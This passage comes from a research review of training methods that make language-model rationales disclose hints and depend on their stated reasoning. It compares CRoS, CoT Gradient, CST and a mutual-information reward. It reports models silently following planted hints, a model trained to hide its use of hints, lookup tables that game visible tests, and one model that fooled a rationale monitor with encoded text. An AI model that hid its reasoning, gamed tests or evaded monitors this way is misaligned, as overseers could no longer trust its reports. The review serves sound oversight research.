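The largest reported gain is in how often the model discloses a hint that changed its answer. Yu and colleagues took questions from 27 ReasoningGym tasks, selected those a model answered correctly, added a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and kept the cases in which the model switched to that answer. After CRoS training, 34.0% of the rationales acknowledged the hint, up from 20.2%. With a stricter keyword search, the figures were 26.0% after training and 12.1% before.

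In one question, about the probability of exactly two heads in six coin flips, the planted metadata gave the wrong answer, 0.24609375. The model trained with adding mistakes set up the right calculation but wrote 0.24609375 as its result. The model trained with CRoS calculated the correct 0.234375, wrote that the metadata gave a different answer, and then gave the metadata's answer as its own.

The second rationale is an improvement because it lets a reader see what happened. But the answer is still wrong, and CRoS made such answers more common. The table shows the acknowledgment rate, a sycophancy score (how readily the model goes along with hints), and the share of unanswerable questions the model refused on three test sets.

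| Training | Hints acknowledged | Sycophancy | AbstentionBench | Impossible Test | SelfAware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0.106 | 70.2% | 11.3% | 51.3% |
| Outcome reward only | 18.8% | 0.139 | 68.7% | 7.6% | 50.7% |
| Early answering | 4.8% | 0.154 | 67.8% | 7.0% | 48.6% |
| CIR | 10.7% | 0.191 | 67.1% | 5.8% | 46.1% |
| Adding mistakes | 16.1% | 0.159 | 68.0% | 6.7% | 48.8% |
| SR | 13.3% | 0.106 | 68.7% | 5.4% | 50.5% |
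| CRoS | 34.0% | 0.218 | 64.9% | 4.0% | 47.1% |

The acknowledgment rate covers only the hints that a model followed, so it doesn't reflect this increase. If the sycophancy score is the share of questions on which the model adopted the hinted answer, the untrained model silently followed a hint on about 8% of questions (0.106 × 0.798), and the model trained with CRoS did so on about 14% (0.218 × 0.66). These rough estimates, based on averages over four kinds of hint, suggest that someone who relies on rationales to detect outside influence would miss more cases after CRoS training, even though the model acknowledges a larger share of the hints it follows.

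Yu and colleagues think that sycophancy may be an unavoidable side effect of making answers depend on rationales, because a model that relies on whatever it has written will also rely on a hint once the hint has entered its reasoning. This is plausible, but it doesn't easily explain their results for CIR. CIR raised sycophancy almost as much as CRoS did, yet they argue that it doesn't make answers depend on the reasoning. Perhaps both rewards train the model to give more weight to any text in its context, including the hint in the question. Planting a hint in the question and then removing it from the rationale would help distinguish the two explanations.

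Part of the decline in refusals comes from reinforcement learning itself. The outcome reward alone lowered all three refusal rates, and CRoS lowered each by almost 4 points more. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that standard reinforcement finetuning can reduce refusals by more than 80%. They largely restored appropriate refusals by making 10% of the training problems unanswerable, with little loss of accuracy on solvable ones. Yu and colleagues didn't try this with CRoS, which gives its bonus only to responses that match a known answer, so their model was never rewarded for declining to answer.

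## Blocking the direct path from question to answer

A model can exploit a reward for making its answers depend on its rationale. Jia and colleagues instead keep the ordinary outcome reward and change how training updates the model, aiming to strengthen the path through the rationale more than the direct path from question to answer. They tried four ways of doing this on models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Most of these methods made the use of a hint or shortcut visible in the rationale, but the models usually kept using it.

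### Deleting the question

The strictest way to block the direct path is to delete the question before the model answers. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained models this way, rewarding rationales that made the correct answer more likely when the question was hidden. Average accuracy on five tasks was 66.6%, compared with 70.2% when the same training left the question visible. Most of the loss came from MMLU, where accuracy was 55.5% instead of 68.7%. The MMLU rationales had at most 150 tokens, which may be too few to include everything that matters in a question and its answer choices.

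Damaging the rationales lowered accuracy by 8.9 points more, on average, in these models than in models that could see the question. Some of this difference is automatic, since a model can't rebuild a damaged rationale without seeing the question. Viteri and colleagues also concede that a model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a rationale to fit, which would create a shortcut from the question to the rationale's conclusion.

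Jia and colleagues' methods are less strict. The model always sees the question when it writes and answers, and only the update changes.

### Attention and gradients

Attention is the only part of these models that moves information between token positions. For each token i, each layer computes a score, z_ij, for every earlier token j. A softmax turns the scores into shares, which determine how much information token i receives from each of those tokens. For example, if an answer token's only scores are 2 for a question token and 1 for a rationale token, the shares are 0.73 and 0.27.

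A gradient tells the trainer how the loss would change if a parameter of the model changed slightly. To calculate gradients, a program works backward from the loss through the same connections that produced the output. If a model earns a reward by copying a hint from the question, an ordinary update strengthens whatever produced that answer, including the answer tokens' attention to the hint. Each of the four methods interferes with this at a different point. (Attention can also supply a reward: Höth, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *AtManRL*, reward rationales whose tokens matter to the correct answer when a trained mask alters attention.)

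### The update mask

The update mask hides the question from the answer while the trainer computes the loss:

z_ij ← −∞ for every answer token i and question token j

In the example above, the shares become 0 and 1. The question can now affect the answer only through the rationale's tokens, which can still attend to the question.

The drawback is that the model sees the question both when it generates responses and when it is used after training, but the update adjusts it as if the question were hidden. This can distort GRPO, which compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model sampled it. Suppose an answer token has a probability of 0.9 with the question visible and 0.3 with it masked. If the trainer compares the masked probability with the unmasked one, the token's probability appears to have fallen by a factor of three before the model has learned anything.

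*CASE* avoids the mismatch by keeping a similar mask in place when the model answers, but it leaves the answer choices visible. For Llama-3.1-8B without extra training, the mask lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 84.4% on a set of hard science questions and raised it from 92.2% to 93.4% on an easier set. Yes-or-no questions need more care because the mask can hide the statement the model has to judge. On StrategyQA, a trained model was 76.6% accurate with 80% of the question's tokens masked and 71.4% accurate with all of them masked.

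Even a permanent mask doesn't force the information through the rationale's text. The rationale's hidden states formed while the question was visible, so they can hold information about it that the words don't express. *CASE* acknowledges this, and three other papers suggest that the leak could be large:

- *MEMENTO* (2026) trained models to summarize blocks of their reasoning and then masked the original blocks. Qwen3-8B solved 66.1% of a set of competition problems this way. When the program recomputed the summaries' hidden states without access to the blocks, accuracy fell to 50.8%, although the text of each summary was the same.
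- DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, put a secret code before a long stretch of filler text and removed the code's own states from memory. Two of their five models still picked the code from four options at least 97% of the time, while the smallest model did little better than chance.
- *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copied the hidden state of a single rationale token into a run in which the model answered directly. Some of these states helped the model reach the correct answer even though the original rationale had led to a wrong one.

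A model trained with the update mask could therefore learn to carry a hint in its hidden states while writing about something else in its reasoning. Only an experiment can show whether it writes the hint down.

### The gradient mask

The gradient mask leaves the model's computation unchanged and blocks only the backward calculation. Let G_ij be 1 if i is an answer token and j is a question token, and 0 otherwise. Each score becomes:

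z̃_ij = sg(G_ij × z_ij) + (1 − G_ij) × z_ij

The function sg, for "stop-gradient", returns its input but makes the backward calculation treat it as a constant. The shares in the example stay at 0.73 and 0.27, so the update uses the same model that wrote the response, but a reward can no longer directly increase the 0.73 share.

This formula is probably incomplete. The information a token passes on depends on its share and on its content, the numbers that the share multiplies. The formula stops only the gradient to the shares, so the update could still change the content that the question's tokens pass to the answer. Jia and colleagues' summary of the method lists both gradients as blocked, so anyone who reimplements the method should block both.

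A more basic weakness is that the gradient mask leaves the direct path working. A model that can already copy from the question into its answer keeps that ability, and training can still improve how it processes the information that reaches the answer tokens.

### CoT Gradient

CoT Gradient restricts which positions can change the model's parameters. Most of these parameters are in linear layers, which multiply an input X by a table of parameters W and add a constant b. Let m be 1 at the rationale's positions and 0 elsewhere. Each layer then computes:

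Y = (X ⊙ m)W + (X ⊙ (1 − m)) sg(W) + b

The symbol ⊙ multiplies each position's input by that position's entry in m. The two parts add up to XW, so the output is unchanged, but W receives a gradient only from the rationale's positions.

The gradient for a single parameter is a sum over positions, where each position contributes its input times the error signal backpropagated from the loss. Suppose the inputs at a question, a rationale and an answer token are 2, 1 and 3, and the error signals are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The ordinary gradient is 0.2 + 0.4 + 1.5 = 2.1, most of it from the answer token, while CoT Gradient keeps only the rationale token's contribution of 0.4.

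The answer still influences this update because answer tokens attend to the rationale, so their error signal travels back to the rationale's positions. *EKLAV* (2026) describes the same route in another training method and points out that its existence doesn't prove that answers depend on the reasoning. Unlike CoT Gradient, the method in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) leaves the answer tokens out of the loss entirely.

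The separation between positions isn't complete. The model uses the same parameters at every position, so a change learned at the rationale's positions also alters how the model uses the question when it produces the answer. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports what may be a similar spillover in the opposite setup, where a model was trained on moral arguments with the policy gradient kept away from the rationale. The answers still came to repeat less of the rationale's wording, which the paper warns could separate a model's stated justification from its verdict.

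### FACT

FACT (Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training) makes the question a less reliable source during the update. The trainer first calculates which small change to the question's hidden states would increase the loss most, and then trains the model with that change in place:

δ* = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to δ, at δ = 0)

Here δ is the change, and ε sets its size. With ε = 0.05, gradients of 0.3, −0.02 and 0.7 give changes of +0.05, −0.05 and +0.05. Jia and colleagues applied the change to the question's embeddings, with ε = 0.05 for the two smaller Gemma models and 0.2 for the largest.

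The rationale's tokens also attend to the distorted question, so FACT disturbs both the direct path to the answer and the path through the rationale. But the words of the rationale stay intact, which makes them a more reliable source for the answer than the question. Like the update mask, FACT trains the model under conditions that differ from normal use, though the model can still read the question.

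### What the methods cost

The table shows how each method's overhead grows. The whole text has s tokens, p of them in the question. The model has L layers with n attention heads each, and each hidden state has d numbers. FACT changes the states at layer ℓ.

| Method | Extra computing | Extra memory | Works with fast attention software | Output during the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update mask | s² × n × L | s² × n × L | No | Changed |
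| Gradient mask | s² × n × L | s² × n × L | No | Same as in use |
| CoT Gradient | s × d² × L | s × d × L | Yes | Same as in use |
| FACT | (L − ℓ) × s × d² | p × d | Yes | Changed |

Jia and colleagues' two masks require the full table of attention scores, which has one entry per pair of tokens in each head. FlashAttention, the standard fast software, never stores that table. The longest texts in their code experiment have 2,816 tokens, so each head needs about 8 million entries. The longest in their main mathematics experiment have 11,024 tokens, so each head needs about 122 million, and they considered both masks infeasible there.

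Better software could probably remove much of this overhead, since the masks only have to separate two continuous blocks of text. *MEMENTO*'s masks work with ordinary FlashAttention during generation because the program deletes the masked tokens from memory. CoT Gradient's extra computation also looks avoidable. As written, it multiplies by W twice in each layer, but it could multiply once and drop the unwanted positions when calculating the gradient.

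### Arithmetic with a professor's guess

In the first experiment, Jia and colleagues trained Gemma-3-1B on multiplication and division problems. Each prompt included a Stanford professor's guess at the answer. The guess was right 75% of the time, so a model that always copied it would be 75% accurate without doing any arithmetic.

Ordinary GRPO taught the model to do roughly that. Its accuracy leveled off near 75%, and it followed wrong guesses more often as training went on, but its rationales seldom contained the guess. In a separate project, Singhal and Kumar's *Believe it or Not* deliberately used GRPO to train the same small model to hide its use of hints. The trained model reached 98% accuracy with hints and 38% without them, and never mentioned a hint.

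All four methods substantially increased the share of rationales that contained the guess. Most leveled off near 75% accuracy, so they made the copying visible but did not stop it. On problems with a wrong guess, CoT Gradient was substantially more accurate than ordinary GRPO and the other three methods. It seems to have taught the model to do some of the arithmetic.

However, the measure of disclosure is weak. Jia and colleagues count a rationale as mentioning the hint if it contains the guessed number. When the guess is right, a model that ignores the professor and solves the problem correctly also writes that number, so an honest and perfectly accurate model would score at least 75%. A higher score shows that more rationales state a possible answer. That is better than an empty rationale, but it doesn't show that the model acknowledged the professor.

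A second test comes closer to measuring dependence. Jia and colleagues changed the guess either in the question or in the rationale, and measured how far each change moved the answer's probabilities, using KL divergence. They combined the two results into a score between −1 and 1:

score = (KL from changing the rationale − KL from changing the question) / (sum of the two)

If changing the rationale moves the answer by 0.6 and changing the question moves it by 0.2, the score is (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5. The three changes to the number were reversing its sign, doubling it and replacing it with a random one. With ordinary GRPO, the score became more negative during training. It stayed near or above zero with CoT Gradient and both masks, while FACT's improvement was less consistent.

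This is good evidence that the methods shifted influence toward the rationale. But a score of zero means that the question and the rationale matter equally, so the models still used the direct path. The score may also partly overlap with the measure of disclosure. If a rationale doesn't contain the guess, there is nothing in it to change, and such cases push the score toward −1 unless the test excludes them.

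### Code that passes only the visible tests

In the second experiment, Gemma-3-4B received a faulty program and a few tests, and earned a reward for returning code that passed the tests. It could do this without fixing the program by writing a lookup table that lists the expected output for each test input, but such code fails on new inputs.

None of the methods prevented this. With all of them, and with ordinary GRPO, the pass rate on visible tests quickly approached 100%, the pass rate on hidden tests stalled at about 32%, and lookup tables became more common.

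After ordinary GRPO, the rationale almost never contained the lookup table that followed in the answer. The gradient mask did no better, perhaps because a model that can already copy tests from the question doesn't need to learn a new direct path. The update mask, FACT and CoT Gradient all made the shortcut visible in the rationale much more often, and CoT Gradient did so most consistently. When a language model judged whether the rationales revealed the shortcut, the pattern was the same, and nearly all the CoT Gradient rationales revealed it. Results for Gemma-3-12B were similar.

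In one published problem, the task is to check whether a small grid appears inside a larger one, and the prompt forbids lookup tables. The model trained with ordinary GRPO discussed edge cases such as empty input, then answered with a lookup table of all eight visible tests. The model trained with CoT Gradient also began with edge cases, but it then wrote the lookup table in its rationale, presented it as a corrected version of the program, and gave it as its answer.

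This rationale shows what the model is about to do, but it doesn't include an acknowledgment that the table breaks the rules or a reason for choosing it. The rationale is also of limited practical use here, because anyone who reads the final code can see the table. Disclosure would matter more for a shortcut that isn't visible in the answer.

The example also suggests that a model could easily satisfy the other measures by drafting its whole answer in the rationale and then copying it. The answer would then depend on the rationale, and a second model could predict it with near certainty. In this experiment, the methods that exposed lookup tables also reduced the answer's direct dependence on the question, as measured by gradients. But drafting may only move the shortcut earlier, so that the draft depends directly on the question and not on the reasoning before it. Changing the text before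 the draft and letting the model continue would show whether that reasoning influences the draft.

### Hints that the model never saw in training

The third experiment is the most important for practical use, because the training contained no hints or shortcuts. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems from DAPO-Math, comparing ordinary GRPO with CoT Gradient. They left out both masks because these need a lot of computing resources on long texts. They also left out FACT, although it doesn't have that problem. During training, they tested the models on 1,000 other problems, with and without a wrong hint.

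Without hints, the model trained with CoT Gradient was as accurate throughout training as the one trained with ordinary GRPO. The two also followed wrong hints about equally often. Among the cases where a model followed the hint, fewer and fewer of the GRPO model's rationales disclosed it as training progressed. With CoT Gradient, the share of rationales that explicitly acknowledged the hint remained stable, and the share that contained its value rose to about 90%.

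The explicit acknowledgments are better evidence than the 90% figure. When a model follows a wrong hint, the hint's value is its answer, so any rationale that ends by stating the answer counts toward the 90%. CoT Gradient didn't increase explicit acknowledgment, but it did prevent a decline, which is useful. Since both models followed hints at similar rates, CoT Gradient must also have reduced the number of hints that the model followed silently, while CRoS probably increased it.

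Disclosure can improve without a drop in susceptibility because these methods affect the route by which a hint reaches the answer, and a model can be misled just as easily through its rationale. In the arithmetic experiment, the reward even favored following the professor unless the model could do better than 75% by itself. *Consistency Is Not Validity* found something similar in moral arguments. When the update could also affect the rationale, the model wrote longer rationales on a test of sycophancy but accepted the user's framing more often.

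Sending a hint through the rationale also doesn't guarantee that a reader will see it, as Zaman and Srivastava found. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, the hint was a single number and the shortcut was a recognizable block of code, both easy to write down and find. A vague influence, such as a user's apparent political views, could shape a whole rationale without appearing in any one sentence.

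Jia and colleagues say they haven't tested subtler shortcuts, larger frontier models or long tasks in which a model acts as an agent. They describe their gradient and entropy measures as diagnostics rather than definitive causal tests. CoT Gradient is still the most promising of the four methods because it leaves the model's output unchanged during the update, works with fast attention software and gave the most consistent disclosure. It could also be combined with a reward that discourages following hints, but Jia and colleagues didn't try this.

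## Rewarding rationales that predict the model's answers to altered questions

CoT Gradient kept a model from hiding hints without rewarding it for mentioning them. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train for disclosure more directly. They change the question instead of the rationale, and test whether a second model can use the original rationale to predict the first model's answer to the changed question. LAS and SR also use a second model, but only to predict answers to the original question. Counterfactual Simulation Training (CST) greatly improves the disclosure of planted cues, but it doesn't test whether the answer depends on the rationale.

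### A comment that marks the wrong answer

One of their questions asks how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive. Choice A is four times as much, and choice B, the correct one, is twice as much. The prompt also contains a planted cue, a code-style comment that marks A as correct. The comment leads gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to answer A.

Before CST, the model's rationale gave no reason for its answer except that A was correct. A second model, the simulator, reads this rationale and predicts what the first model would answer without the comment. Nothing in the rationale suggests a different answer, so the simulator would naturally predict A, which is wrong.

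After CST, the rationale includes the calculation that the force doubles. It then states that the comment marks "four times as much" and that this seems physically wrong, but follows the comment anyway. The simulator can now correctly predict B. The model's answer is still wrong because CST doesn't discourage following cues. A rationale that attributes an answer to a cue that didn't change it also misleads the simulator, so the model can't do well by citing a cue every time.

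### How the training works

With planted cues, each round of training has five steps:

1. A program adds a cue to a question. The altered question is the same question without the cue.
2. The model answers both versions, with a rationale for each.
3. The simulator reads the cued question, the rationale and the answer, and predicts the answer to the version without the cue. It also makes a prediction without the rationale, as a baseline.
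4. If the prediction from the rationale is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the rationale. It tries up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Training makes the successful rationales more likely and the failed ones less likely.

The loss for a pair of rationales is:

loss = −R × log p(good rationale and answer) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(bad rationale and answer))

The weight R is 5 when reading the rationale changed the simulator's prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong. These are mostly cases in which the cue changed the answer, so a large R also teaches the model to follow cues. Hase and Potts chose 5 because it kept the rate of following cues roughly constant in large models. A lower weight could both reduce that rate and improve the simulator's predictions.

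As written, the second term of the loss has almost no effect. If a rationale has 150 tokens with an average probability of 0.9 each, its total probability is about one in seven million, and log(1 − p) is practically zero whatever the model does. This would explain why changing the 0.4 to 0.1 or 1 made little difference. The formula may be shorthand for a loss on each token, which would have more effect.

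CST relies heavily on the rewriting step. The copy of the model receives a description of the cue and the reasoning the model produced without the cue. It is told to argue for the answer the model gives without the cue, then state that the cue changes its answer, and end with the answer the model gave with the cue. With planted cues, nearly all rewrites succeed and CST samples only one response per question, so training is closer to supervised fine-tuning on corrected rationales than to reinforcement learning.

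Hase and Potts compared this with reinforcement learning alone, which sampled eight responses per question and had no rewrites. They claim that rewriting is five times more efficient because it reached a score of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten. On cues that the model hadn't seen in training, rewriting reached 81%, while reinforcement learning leveled off at about 67% and made the rationales a third longer. Rewriting is faster partly because its instructions tell the model how to admit using the cue, which a model trained with reinforcement learning alone has to find by trial and error. Writing these instructions requires the trainer to know what the cue is.

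### Results with planted cues

The main experiments trained gpt-oss-120b on four sets of two-choice questions: two of ethical judgments, one of law questions, and SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. The cues included a professor's opinion, the user's own opinion and a leaked answer key.

The headline gain of 35 points in "monitor accuracy" is a gain in a different measure, the G-mean. Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator recognizes, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly attributes to the question:

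G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

This measure prevents a simulator from scoring well by assuming that cues never matter. Across the four datasets, CST raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 points. The baseline without the rationale stayed flat, so the gain came from the rationales rather than from changes in the answers. On SNLI, recall rose from 12% to 87% with false alarms below 3%. At those rates, the G-mean would have risen from about 34% to 92%, a gain of 58 points, which is outside the reported range. At least one of the published figures must be wrong or come from a different calculation.

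CST raised the G-mean much more than careful prompting did. For Qwen3-235B, the largest model trained, the best prompt described the whole test to the model and raised the G-mean by 11 points, while CST raised it by 36. Larger models also improved more with CST. On unfamiliar cues, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B both started at 35%, and CST brought them to 61% and 70%.

The skill carried over to new subjects. After training on MMLU, the smaller gpt-oss-20b went from 25% to 72% on medical exam questions. The reordering reward CRoS raised hint acknowledgment much less, but that increase was a side effect and was measured differently.

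CST failed on cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment that marks a choice as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the G-mean on such cues rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues that favor an answer. Hase and Potts trained on the same four dissuading cues that they used in the test, and the model fit the training examples perfectly but didn't generalize to new questions, so the failure isn't simply a lack of transfer from one kind of cue to the other. They suspect that language models handle negation poorly. A model that reliably reports one kind of influence may still fail to report a closely related kind.

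CST did not reward correct answers, and it usually lowered accuracy on the questions by 1 to 2 points. In a separate test, gpt-oss-120b was trained on school science questions, and its accuracy on harder science and engineering problems barely changed (90.2% before training and 90.1% after).

### Results with generic questions

In the second setting, a language model writes a related question, for example by reversing the original or changing a detail. One original question is whether it makes sense for a parent to say they stopped taking their son on summer camping trips because he can swim. In the altered version, the son cannot swim. The model rejects both statements. Before CST, its rationale for the first was that knowing how to swim wouldn't prevent camping, and the simulator wrongly predicted that the model would accept the second. After CST, the rationale added that being unable to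 swim wouldn't matter either, and the simulator predicted correctly.

The simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and part of that gain did not come from the rationales. The fairest measure is how much the rationale improves on a prediction made from the answer alone. This improvement grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 points on one of the ethics sets. On the other ethics set and the law questions, predictions improved because the model's answers had become easier to guess without the rationale. There was no gain on MMLU.

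*Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains models to behave as their stated rules imply, had the same side effect. Training the behavior raised a predictor's accuracy from 73.0% to 78.5% even when the predictor couldn't see the rule. A score for explanations should therefore subtract a baseline measured without them, as CST's evaluation does.

The baseline also matters because a simulator can often predict well by answering the question itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict text classifiers' outputs on a test set where half of those outputs were wrong. A simulator that always gave the correct label would score 50%. With no explanations or examples, the simulators scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have shared many of the classifiers' mistakes. Adding explanations changed few predictions. To guard against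 a simulator predicting well from its own answers, Hase and Potts keep only generic questions on which the simulator and the model disagree about the correct answer.

In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues take the contrast between 35 points and 2 as a sign that results with planted hints overstate how well such training works in general. They are probably right, but the two numbers are on different scales. If a cue changes 20 out of 100 answers, raising recall from 12% to 87% adds 15 correct predictions. A 58-point gain in G-mean is then only a 15-point gain in accuracy, though this is still far more than 2 points.

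A likelier reason for the gap is that the model isn't told which change will be made. When Hase and Potts put the cue in the altered question instead of the original, the model had to describe in advance how a cue missing from its input would affect its answer, and it often discussed the wrong cue. Generic questions pose the same problem, since almost any detail might change.

Better test questions might help. Karvonen and colleagues built a program that searches real conversations for unexpected behavior and tests edits to the prompt until it finds a cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the program renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Training models to predict how such edits would change their own behavior improved their predictions in new settings, including ones with planted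 hints. Training them to write open-ended explanations, which is closer to writing a good rationale, gave mixed results.

### Why a predictive rationale may not matter to the answer

The camping example shows how part of a rationale can help predict the model's answers to altered questions without the original answer depending on it. The boy in the original question can swim, but the new remark, that lacking the skill wouldn't matter, is about a boy who can't. The remark helps the simulator with the altered question but has no obvious role in answering the original one, so deleting it would probably leave the original answer unchanged.

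Planted cues have the same problem. In the question about Mars, the model could copy A directly from the comment and also write an accurate account of doing so. The simulator would predict the model's answers perfectly from that account, even if they didn't depend on it. CST never changes a rationale to see what happens to the answer, so it can't distinguish this model from one whose answer depends on its written decision to follow the comment. Zaman and Srivastava found the reverse case, in which hints changed answers through the rationale even though the rationale didn't mention them.

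One experiment could test both properties on the same questions. A trainer would keep the comment in the question and change the end of the rationale so that the model decides to ignore the comment. If the answer depends on the rationale, it should change to B after this edit and stay at A after a harmless rewording. The simulator's prediction from the original rationale would test the other property. The edit has to target the decision, because inserting an error in the physics shouldn't change the answer of a model that has decided to follow the comment regardless. Nobody has run this test on a model trained with CST.

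### Rationales that other models can continue

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on whether training for disclosure also makes answers depend more on the stated reasoning. Its own method, REMUL, cuts a rationale at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length, and three other models, the listeners, continue from each cut and give an answer. The reward is the number of these nine answers that match the original model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A separate round of supervised fine-tuning, with a loss only on the answer's tokens, then restores accuracy.

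They also trained a model directly to acknowledge hints. The table gives averages over four reasoning benchmarks for Qwen3-14B. The last two columns are the early-answering and adding-mistakes scores, where higher values suggest that the model's answers depend more on its stated reasoning.

| Training | Accuracy | Hint acknowledgment | Early answering | Adding mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.429 | 0.697 |
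| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.389 | 0.680 |
| Hint acknowledgment only | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.389 | 0.672 |
| Listener reward only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.483 | 0.739 |
| Listeners and correct answers in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.428 | 0.697 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.462 | 0.728 |

Rewarding acknowledgment raised it by more than 12 points, but both measures of dependence fell on all four benchmarks. CST may not have this effect, because it uses a different reward and also penalizes false confessions. Still, measuring a rise in acknowledgment can't replace a test of dependence.

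REMUL improved every column, though modestly. With a second model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, accuracy rose by 1.5 points and hint acknowledgment by 2.5. One of the benchmarks has only 120 questions, so its 2-point gain in accuracy for Qwen3-14B amounts to two or three questions. The listeners see the question, so on easy problems they can all reach the same answer even if the rationale is useless. The final fine-tuning may even reduce the answer's dependence on the rationale. If it includes rationales that lead to a wrong answer, it trains the model to give the right one anyway, which would be consistent with REMUL scoring lower than the listener reward alone.

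### Rewarding information shared by the rationale and the answer

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, have the opposite emphasis. They want rationales that expose cheating, but their reward measures something close to dependence. It estimates the mutual information between the rationale and the output for a given question, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. GRPO already samples several responses to each question, so the trainer can exchange their rationales:

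reward = log p(output | its own rationale) − log [average of p(output | rationale) over all the group's rationales]

Suppose a group has four responses, and an output has a probability of 0.9 after its own rationale and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward is ln(0.9/0.3) = 1.10. If the output has a probability of 0.9 after all four rationales, the reward is zero. The trainer also divides the reward by the output's length and caps it.

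This works better for long outputs than for short ones. If every response to a multiple-choice question confidently gives the right letter, swapping the rationales changes nothing and none of them earns a reward. But correct programs can differ in many details, so swapping their rationales can still have an effect.

Anwar and colleagues tested the reward on three tasks, each with a loophole. In programming, the model could pass two visible tests without solving the problem. In mathematics, the checker accepted any negative number. In translating mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, the checker accepted anything that compiled. A monitor, Qwen2.5-7B, read the rationales for signs of cheating, and some runs rewarded the model for appearing honest to it. The table gives the percentage of outputs that cheated, then the percentage that were actually correct.

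| Reward | Programming | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed checker | 95.7 / 3.3 | 99.1 / 0.6 | 85.1 / 13.6 |
| Flawed checker and monitor | 72.0 / 25.4 | 96.9 / 1.4 | 98.4 / 0.6 |
| Flawed checker, monitor and mutual information | 11.9 / 71.2 | 1.3 / 19.0 | 25.8 / 23.3 |
| Accurate checker | 7.0 / 78.3 | 2.6 / 23.6 | 7.2 / 34.1 |

Adding mutual information prevented most of the cheating, whereas CoT Gradient exposed lookup tables but didn't reduce them. Correctness was still 5 to 11 points lower than with an accurate checker. Training gpt-oss-120b on GPQA produced a similar gap, with accuracy of 81.6% under the mutual-information reward and 91.4% under the ordinary one. Two other runs with the mutual-information reward, whose prompts described the grading, reached 90% or more, so the drop may be specific to that run.

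The monitor's accuracy also rose, from 28% to 89% in programming and from 6% to 94% in mathematics, compared with training against the monitor alone. But the models rarely cheated, so a monitor that never flagged cheating would have scored about 88% and 99% on these outputs. A language model's ratings of how fully the rationales covered the steps to the output are better evidence. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rose from 1.7 to 2.6 in programming and from 1.0 to 2.5 in Lean, and hardly changed in mathematics.

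A rationale can also earn this reward by containing a draft of the output. In Lean, 53% of the rationales included the complete final output word for word, compared with none under the accurate checker. Deleting the copied text barely changed the monitor's accuracy, so copying doesn't explain it. But copying makes the reward weaker evidence that the output depends on the reasoning, since the draft may have been written without using it, as with CoT Gradient's lookup tables.

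The reward also doesn't require text that anyone else can read. Anwar and colleagues rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for solving simple equations while making the monitor expect a wrong answer, and added the mutual-information reward in five runs. In one run, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor and wrote out its steps. In three, it partly fooled the monitor, sometimes by writing errors that it then ignored. In the last, it wrote encoded text that the monitor couldn't follow. This run had by far the highest mutual information, although the model solved few of the equations. The reward uses the model's own probabilities, so a private code counts as much as plain reasoning. Using another model's probabilities would remove that advantage, but Anwar and colleagues left this for later work because it would make the reward harder to estimate and optimize.

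## Testing a trained model and counting the accuracy cost

Researchers who propose a training method usually report a dependence score from a test much like the training, along with accuracy on a few sets of questions. The score may only show that the model learned to react to one kind of edit, and the accuracy figures are often too noisy to reveal a small loss. The checks below address both problems, but none of the studies covered so far ran all of them.

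### Models for comparison

Comparing a trained model with its untrained version shows what changed but not why. A trainer also needs a baseline trained with an ordinary objective on the same questions, with the same amount of text and computing budget. Otherwise, gains from extra data can be mistaken for an effect of the new objective, as may have happened with FRODO. Akter and colleagues controlled for this better by giving each method the same number of training tokens, limit on text length and search over settings. On GSM8K, CSR used 147 GPU-hours and the process reward model used 156.

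Another useful baseline is a model trained to answer without a rationale. If it is as accurate as the model that reasons, the task doesn't require written reasoning, and a low dependence score isn't a failure of the method. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* includes this baseline for the outcome reward but not for the CIR and SR rewards, so it doesn't show whether those rewards made the rationales more useful to the model. *Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents* uses a similar baseline for agents. It compares ordinary runs with answer-only runs and runs with an edited rationale, checking whether the available evidence supports the final answer.

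### Edits with a known right response

A model can change its answer when its rationale is edited, even if it doesn't follow the reasoning. To detect this, a trainer needs several kinds of edit, each with a known correct response. The table shows how four hypothetical models would respond if they had to answer immediately after the edited rationale.

| Edit | Follows the reasoning | Ignores the rationale | Only detects errors | Reacts to any edit |
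|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a number that the answer depends on | The answer the new number implies | Original answer | Some other answer | Some other answer |
| Put an error in a step that the answer doesn't depend on | Original answer | Original answer | Some other answer | Some other answer |
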